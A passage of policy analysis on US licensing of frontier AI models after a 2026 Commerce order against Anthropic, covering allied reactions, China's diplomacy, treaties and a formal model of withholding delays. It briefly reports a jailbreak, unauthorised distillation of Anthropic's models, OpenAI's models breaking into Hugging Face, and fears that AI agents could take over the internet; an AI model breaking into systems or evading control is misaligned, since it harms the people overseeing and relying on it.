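Three days after the June letter, G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned about what would happen if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to National Law Review, he said it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report, adds his prediction that nobody would buy American AI if they feared a shutdown at any moment. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted democracies to have free access to advanced AI so that they could protect their critical infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal.

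The Europeans mostly objected to being shut out, and some approved of US restrictions on dangerous models. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the danger, but criticized their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump. He said officials "were pushed and forced to take action" by how Anthropic had advertised its models' ability to find software flaws, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

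The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies outside the United States could use the most advanced American models, partly for cyber defense. This would be a licensing system with an exemption for approved partners. Governments that ask for better terms under an American control still accept that Washington sets the terms, so the request is poor evidence of lost influence. The United States was slow to meet it, though. Nine days after the discussion, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but the organizations that regained access first were American.

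Some of the loudest warnings came from people who gain from distrust of American AI. Macron said that France would spend more on its own AI industry as insurance against a breakdown in cooperation. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that the restrictions confirmed the danger of depending on a few technology giants. Cohere competes with those giants, and Canada has since announced a $1.6 billion investment in it, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*

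CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the damage will be hard to undo because the United States now has to persuade others that it is a reliable supplier. Buyers' doubts can outlast a restriction, as they did with the European satellite makers who dropped American parts. But Macron's prediction about sales has not come true so far, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the shutdown.

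### Countries that depend on foreign models

Woodward and Rogoyski give a longer-term reason to worry. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and their developers built all 50 top-ranked general-purpose models. Almost every other government depends on one or both countries. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument of political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that a country at the hub of a global network gains power over others because it can cut them off.

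Such power can increase influence at first. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an agreement on a giant AI data center campus. Over time, Woodward and Rogoyski argue, coercion encourages countries to seek alternatives. They cite GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000. Because the United States could still deny the service after that, Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own systems, including Europe's Galileo.

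Countries will find AI harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. A navigation system can stay useful for many years if its satellites are replaced, but a national AI model falls behind within months unless its developer keeps spending. On current trends, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and one frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other country is on a credible path to independence from the two leaders, the United States and China.

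Most governments with national AI programs therefore adapt someone else's open-weight model. In 2025, before the June letter, the UAE built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. American models still underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model, according to National Law Review. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its program because it used pre-trained components that were not independent enough.

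These choices depend on which open models are good and cheap, and Commerce did not restrict any American open-weight model in June. If Washington wants national programs to use American models, the supply of strong open ones probably matters more than how long it holds back closed ones.

It's also unclear how much influence over governance China gains when a foreign government builds on Qwen. Alibaba can't control the downloaded copy, and local engineers can retrain it. The retrained model may keep some of Qwen's original behavior, such as evasive answers on subjects that are sensitive in China, but using Qwen doesn't commit Singapore to Chinese AI law or to voting with Beijing.

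The hedging that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend could help China more than if customers left American suppliers outright. They advise organizations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. They name only two producer countries, the US and China, so an American company's customer who follows this advice would add a Chinese supplier. In a memorandum a week before the letter to Anthropic, the US government similarly told its national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

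### China's governance diplomacy

China has spent several years presenting itself as the country that wants international rules for AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan in 2024 to help other countries build AI capacity, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. At a UN meeting on 5 May 2026, a Chinese vice minister promoted the country's role in shaping AI frameworks.

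Wong and Fedasiuk think this campaign's talk of inclusiveness and development wins support in developing countries. They warn that if Beijing's standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices. They concede that China's engagement may be more performative than substantive, but argue that it still earns goodwill.

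Goodwill toward China is difficult to turn into rules, because the three Chinese initiatives are general statements that a developing country can welcome without changing its laws. Wong and Fedasiuk's warning is more convincing about technical standards, since a country that writes its procurement rules around Chinese tests would require American companies to pass those tests too.

China's campaign began long before June 2026, so licensing did not cause it. In an article published three weeks before the letter, Wong and Fedasiuk urge Washington to take part in international negotiations instead of treating them as a threat to its sovereignty.

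The June restrictions may have given China's diplomats a useful example to cite. Xi Jinping said in July that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. But Li had warned a year earlier that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries, so the restrictions mostly made an old complaint more persuasive.

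China could undermine its own message by restricting its models. If Beijing withheld its best ones, governments that had adopted Chinese AI so that Washington couldn't cut off their access would learn that Beijing could cut it off too. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* urges the United States to stay open while Beijing becomes more controlling. AEI's suggestion that a Chinese model released in June may match Mythos at cybersecurity is hard to reconcile with Kimi K3's weak hacking results in July, but the case for openness doesn't depend on that claim.

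### What the United States signed and refused

The US government has turned down several chances to shape international rules for reasons that have nothing to do with licensing. Katz (2025) reported in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'* that both governments declined to sign a Paris summit statement that 60 countries and organizations, including China, had signed. In his speech at the summit, 16 months before the letter to Anthropic, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's regulation of technology companies.

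A year later, the administration signed a declaration it preferred. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* reports that more than 80 countries joined the United States in the non-binding declaration, which favored voluntary, industry-led measures. International opinion had moved toward the American position, which suggests that the United States had plenty of influence in February 2026 despite refusing to sign the year before.

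In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 other countries had just called for binding safety measures. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN to ask for the kind of oversight he had rejected. The next day China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework", according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). China had not signed the leaders' call either, but its ambassador sounded willing to negotiate.

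On 9 November Macron brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report from the German news agency dpa, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the video meeting, but the United States did not sign. Britain and Japan also took part. Neither is on dpa's list, though Global News counts Japan as an endorser.

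The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating AI risks and to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test their models and build in ways to shut them down. None of this is binding, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, so American companies helped set expectations that their government did not endorse. The framework is supposed to build on the work of an international network of government testing institutes, whose first meeting the United States hosted in 2024.

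| Text | What it supports | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | A binding treaty on AI and human rights | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Stronger international governance | Declined |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Voluntary measures led by industry | Signed |
| Leaders' call before the UN assembly, September 2026 | Binding safety measures | Did not sign |
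| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared testing and incident alerts | Took part, did not sign |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI | Led it |

The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the United States among the signatories, because the Biden administration had signed the convention. Since Trump returned to office, the US government has signed texts about voluntary measures and supply chains and stayed out of those that call for international oversight, both before and after June 2026. There is no reason to think it would have signed the Paris Call if the Commerce Department had never written to Anthropic.

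The restrictions may still have encouraged other governments to go ahead without the United States. The Paris meeting continued discussions from the June G7 summit, which the Anthropic dispute had overshadowed. However, France had sought a leading role since at least the 2025 summit, and Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Canada, Germany sign AI declaration, launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). The June letter probably made existing plans more urgent.

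Allies continued to sign American agreements too. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain joined the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. India signed despite Modi's complaint in June. But the declaration covers matters such as energy, logistics and digital platforms, so signing it shows that these governments want to be part of American supply chains and gives little indication of whether they would adopt American safety rules.

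### Licensing as a model for other countries

A public licensing law could increase American influence by giving other governments something to copy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that the United States and its partners should not rely on export controls alone. It suggested several layers of control, including formal limits on access to running models. A leading British think tank was thus open to the kind of control that Commerce imposed in its June letter, provided that partners shared it.

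Some allies want stronger checks on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, reports that on 30 November Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that includes independent checks and disclosure of risks. Britain has also offered other countries AISI's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but said that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

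Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An American law requiring outside tests before release would fit this approach well. Britain could adopt the same tests or accept American results.

Britain would have much less use for the export part of the law. It has few models to withhold from foreigners because it has no frontier developer, since Google owns DeepMind. China is the country best placed to copy American export licensing, and it could then cut off updates to the models that other governments build on. Most countries would therefore find a domestic testing law more useful to copy than an export control.

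Trump's position makes either kind of law harder to promote. Speaking about AI, he told the UN that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. Other governments may reasonably wonder why they should copy American restrictions when the president opposes restrictions on principle.

### Licensing by unpublished letter

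Much of the anger over the June letter was about how Commerce handled it, though critics often treat the letter as a test of licensing in general. Foreign governments had no warning, no published criteria and, at first, no exemptions, and they could not read the letter. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that outsiders know the letter's scope and reasons mostly second-hand. Besides the jailbreak, it mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

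An ally seeking an exemption would need to know which explanation was right. If the problem was the jailbreak, Anthropic had to improve its safeguards, and the ally could do little. If officials feared that Chinese users were gaining access, the ally could offer stricter checks on who used the model in its territory.

Woodward and Rogoyski want Washington to publish its criteria, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer remedies when it withdraws access. These changes would answer most of Macron's complaint while letting the United States withhold a dangerous model, but he would still depend on American goodwill. Europe went ahead with Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, even after the United States stopped degrading GPS, because Washington could still switch GPS off.

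Publishing the rules would not be enough by itself. Washington published the AI Diffusion Rule in full, but allies it ranked in the middle tier still criticized it strongly.

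## Weighing the cost of a delay against the harm it prevents

Losing customers to foreign developers is a reason to stop holding models back only if the loss outweighs the harm a delay prevents. Supporters of delay say it gives defenders time to fix their software, gives the developer time to repair its safeguards, and leaves foreign developers less to copy.

A delay helps defenders only if they get the model, or its findings, before attackers do. Anthropic voluntarily tried to give them that head start in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview off general release. The model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that people thought were highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. The June order had the opposite effect, because it led Anthropic to cut off its vetted defenders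 for two weeks along with everyone else.

A delay to repair safeguards needs to last only as long as the repair. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within the 18 days that Fable 5 was off the market. The third benefit depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models, and analysts disagree about how much that is.

### A model of who gets delayed

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to work out which groups a delay holds back. A developer has finished a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and has four choices:

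- keep the model behind its own service
- give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
- publish the weights with safeguards
- publish the weights with few safeguards

A licensing delay affects three groups differently. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can try to get the same ability by stealing the weights, distilling the model or using a foreign one. Casual attackers mostly depend on easy public access. Defenders are spread across many organizations and may find a substitute more slowly than a state agency would.

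| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λS, λD | Rate per year at which sophisticated attackers and defenders find a substitute |
| qS, qD | How much the model adds to each group's ability |
| n, η | How many defenders a policy reaches, and how much extra protection wider participation brings |
| μ | Rate per year at which selected defenders put protection in place |
| τ | Length of the selected defenders' head start, in years |
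| m | Harm per year from casual attackers |
| δ, f | Share of casual misuse that safeguards deter, and share of defensive work they obstruct |
| b | Other benefits per year, such as privacy and competition |
| I | One-time loss from a release that nobody can reverse |
| ρ | Discount rate, which makes later harms and benefits count for less |

If a group finds a substitute at rate λ per year, the probability that it has found one by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who would wait just over a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who would wait about 17 months.

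Each policy's score is the total of b − H over time, discounted by e^(−ρt), minus I. H is the expected harm per year, which equals m plus an amount that grows faster and faster as sophisticated attackers' ability pulls ahead of defenders'.

Commey assumes that the developer keeps to the release plan it announces, that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, independently of the others, and that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none. The analyst also has to supply the cost of a catastrophe, because the model can't estimate it.

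Under these assumptions, releasing the model adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected ability by year *t*, which is the model's usefulness to the group multiplied by the chance that the group would still have lacked a substitute. With Commey's rates and q = 1 for both groups, release adds 0.50 to defenders' ability after a year and 0.39 to sophisticated attackers' ability, so withholding the model sets defenders back more. If attackers instead find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 to attackers' ability and 0.22 to defenders', so withholding mainly delays attackers.

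Casual attackers complicate this, because they may have almost no other way to get the ability. They could therefore gain nearly its full value from a model's release, and a government could reasonably withhold the model because of them, even if spies already had something as good.

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the model behind the developer's service was best in 18% of them, but the share ranged from 2.5% where casual misuse was lowest to 38% where it was highest. Widening the range of allowed inputs raised the overall share to 32%, and narrowing it cut the share to 8%. These percentages mostly reflect the ranges Commey chose, so they don't measure how often withholding a model is right in practice.

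### What a foreign substitute changes

If a hostile government already has an equally good foreign model, withholding the American one leaves that government's ability unchanged and deprives defenders of a tool. In Commey's model, releasing the weights with safeguards is then better if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the extra casual misuse, exceeds the discount rate times the irreversible loss. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, an irreversible loss of $10 billion would mean the net gain had to exceed $3.5 billion a year to justify release.

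A foreign substitute also shortens any head start for defenders. Their early access counts only if they deploy a fix before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of that is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

If defenders take two years on average to deploy a fix and attackers take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time. A permanent one would raise that by less than a percentage point. Faster patching would help much more. With Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders take nearly five months to deploy a fix, a 60-day head start succeeds about 31% of the time.

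A substitute has to match the ability that worries officials, and Kimi K3 did not match the best American models at hacking in July. Price matters too, especially for casual attackers. Commey cites AISI estimates that one long simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How far the model applies to hosted access

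Commey compares ways of releasing weights, but the June order restricted models whose weights never left Anthropic's servers. The reasoning about substitutes still applies, because an attacker who can't use Fable 5 also looks for alternatives. The comparison between the four policies carries over less well, so the finding that open weights often come out ahead isn't evidence that Commerce should have left Fable 5 on sale.

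The irreversible loss, I, is much smaller for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw access. That weakens the case for a long delay before release, since officials can allow the release and act if something goes wrong. Some loss remains, because anyone who has already used the model to break into a network or train a copy keeps the result.

Commey's model also groups people by what they want to do, not by nationality as an export licence does. The June order puts a French hospital in the same group as a Russian intelligence agency, and an American criminal in the other group. The model doesn't treat sudden withdrawal as a separate risk, although that was foreign customers' main complaint.

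The assumption of independent substitution is also a problem, because when a Chinese developer publishes a strong open-weight model, attackers and defenders can both get it on the same day. Some groups may still benefit sooner than others, since a bank may need months to approve a Chinese model and a casual attacker may lack the hardware to run a large one.

### A 60-day hold, worked through

Suppose officials hold an American model for 60 days because it is unusually good at hacking. The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

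- Each day that attackers lack the ability prevents $10 million of damage.
- Each day of the hold costs legitimate users and the developer $4 million.
- If a foreign equal arrives during the hold, some customers move to it permanently, which costs another $100 million.
- Attackers can use the foreign model as soon as it comes out.

| | Foreign equal on day 30 | Foreign equal on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
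| Days attackers are delayed | 30 | 60 |
| Damage prevented | $300 million | $600 million |
| Cost of the hold | $240 million | $240 million |
| Customers lost permanently | $100 million | $0 |
| Net result | −$40 million | +$360 million |

If the equivalent foreign model arrives on day 30, the second month of the hold prevents no further harm. A hold that ended that day would cost $120 million and lose no customers permanently, for a net gain of $180 million. The full 60-day hold produces a net gain only if the foreign model takes more than 34 days to arrive.

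A more dangerous model could justify a hold, but not one that continues after attackers have another source. If each day of delay prevented $100 million of damage until an equally capable foreign model became available on day 30, the 60-day hold would still produce a net gain of $2.66 billion, but ending it on day 30 would produce $2.88 billion.

Officials can't know in advance when an equal foreign model will appear. If the two dates are equally likely, a fixed 60-day hold gains $160 million on average, while a hold that ends early if an equal appears gains $270 million. Requiring officials to review the hold when a foreign model comes out is therefore worth $110 million in this example, more than a quarter of the hold's best-case gain.

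The result also depends on whether defenders get early access. If selected defenders have the model from the first day and take 60 days on average to deploy a fix, about 39% finish before day 30 and 63% before day 60. If the hold also denies them access, they can't use the model to prepare, and much of the damage the hold seems to prevent happens later instead.

The 200-day case is closer to the hacking gap of six to seven months that Epoch AI measured in October. A 30-day gap is shorter than recent estimates, even those for general work, but officials could face a gap that short if a foreign release were imminent.

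### Whether restriction moves users out of sight

The worked example leaves out how safety changes when customers switch providers. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative can move the risk somewhere harder to see. He expects people to use unapproved tools, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to shift to providers outside Western rules. He thinks more of the activity would stay auditable if governments paired restrictions with something like subsidized access to monitored cloud services.

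He is mainly concerned with restrictions on open weights, but his mechanism applies at least as well to hosted models, because developers can no longer monitor customers who switch from those models to downloaded weights.

His evidence is much weaker than the theory. The chip smuggling he cites, including one network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, is diversion rather than displacement, since the buyers still wanted the American product.

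Employers imposed the bans in his survey about staff using prohibited AI tools, and an employee who secretly uses ChatGPT at work is still using an American developer's monitored service. Hugging Face's growth to more than two million public models by 2025 came before the June order and while hosted American models were widely available, so restriction can't explain most of it.

Armed drones are a better precedent than any of these, because some governments that could not buy American ones turned to a seller with fewer conditions. Gomes concedes that licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain. That claim is plausible. On the evidence so far, displacement is a risk officials should watch for, but not a reason to expect a short hold to make things worse.

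### Whether slower American releases slow Chinese developers

The worked example also treats the foreign model's arrival date as fixed. If Chinese developers learn from American models, holding back the American model may delay the Chinese one too. According to Business Standard, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who slows down when the boat does.

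The best-known way to learn from a model is distillation. CNAS (2026) notes that developers also use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over copying without permission. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models.

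ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares trailing AI developers to cyclists "drafting", or saving energy by riding close behind a leader. A developer a few months behind can use efficiency methods that others have already proved, or buy training data after its price has dropped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers or rebuild breakthroughs from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

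ChinaTalk relies on an IFP estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs catch up. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months fits the observed gap, which has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. But IFP had little direct evidence on distillation, and a gap of that size could also come from Chinese developers using their chips well.

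The effect on a hold depends on how much of it passes through to the follower. Let *L* be the American lead, *H* the length of the hold and *s* the share of the hold that also delays the Chinese model. After the hold, the remaining lead is

L − (1 − s) × H

A 60-day hold on a model with a 93-day lead leaves a lead of 33 days if *s* is 0, 63 days if *s* is 0.5, and 93 days if *s* is 1. ChinaTalk suggests that *s* would be close to 1 for a six-month hold, because Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. IFP's estimate doesn't determine *s*, since it measures how far copying has closed the gap, not how quickly progress would slow if copying stopped for a few weeks.

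Chinese developers' record somewhat supports a positive *s*. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and used them mostly for coding by AI agents. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba later ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and lag further behind in hacking, where American safeguards leave them less to copy. However, coding is a large market, so Chinese developers might have concentrated on it anyway.

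*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes the copying explanation, arguing that data from the best models gives a developer a good start in teaching a model to reason but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, likewise reports that Chinese labs have found cheaper ways to run parts of their models. ChinaTalk replies that labs with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect Chinese labs to find more such improvements.

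New defenses against distillation may provide a better test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests they have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap between US and Chinese models could grow to nine months. If it does, the November rule on rented chips may be part of the reason.

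Even if *s* is large, the kind of hold matters. Distillers already use thousands of accounts and foreign resellers, so an order that blocks only declared foreigners would probably miss many of them. Keeping the model from everyone would stop them, but it would also do the most harm to legitimate users. A hold also doesn't hide the achievement, since rivals knew such a model was possible once Anthropic had announced what Mythos Preview could do.

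During a hold, the developer can also use its unreleased model to build the next one. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the actual American lead and perhaps widen it. But customers can't buy an unreleased model, so the lead they see could still shrink.

### Amodei on pacing and the American lead

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a limited government power to block unsafe models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or reverse a release only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up those risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism.

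Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not halt training. His reasons are that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

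Pacing slows the building of models and a licence restricts who may use them, but competition limits both in the same way. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead if American developers slow down by more than that lead.

Under the formula for a hold, the lead runs out when the total delay reaches L / (1 − s), where L is the lead and s is the share of the slowdown that passes through to China. With a seven-month lead and no effect on Chinese developers, American developers can fall only seven months behind their old schedule before China catches up, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. If half of the slowdown passes through, American developers can fall 14 months behind. His plan therefore needs a longer lead, a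 Chinese industry that depends heavily on American models, or an agreement with Beijing.

He would restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, close off remote access to data centers and prevent the theft of model weights, Kumari reports. He thinks these measures could widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Washington hesitates because China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

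President Trump rejects pacing, and his former adviser David Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This reasoning holds only if a month of American delay shortens the lead by a full month, that is, if *s* is close to 0.

Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, worries that the need to get further ahead first will become a permanent excuse not to regulate, because nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Licensing has the same problem, since officials who never name an acceptable lead can always argue that a delay would shrink the lead too much.

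The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes Amodei for asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if chip controls slow Chinese developers more than the slowdown holds back American ones. But the article describes a formal model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, not when its chip supply is cut.
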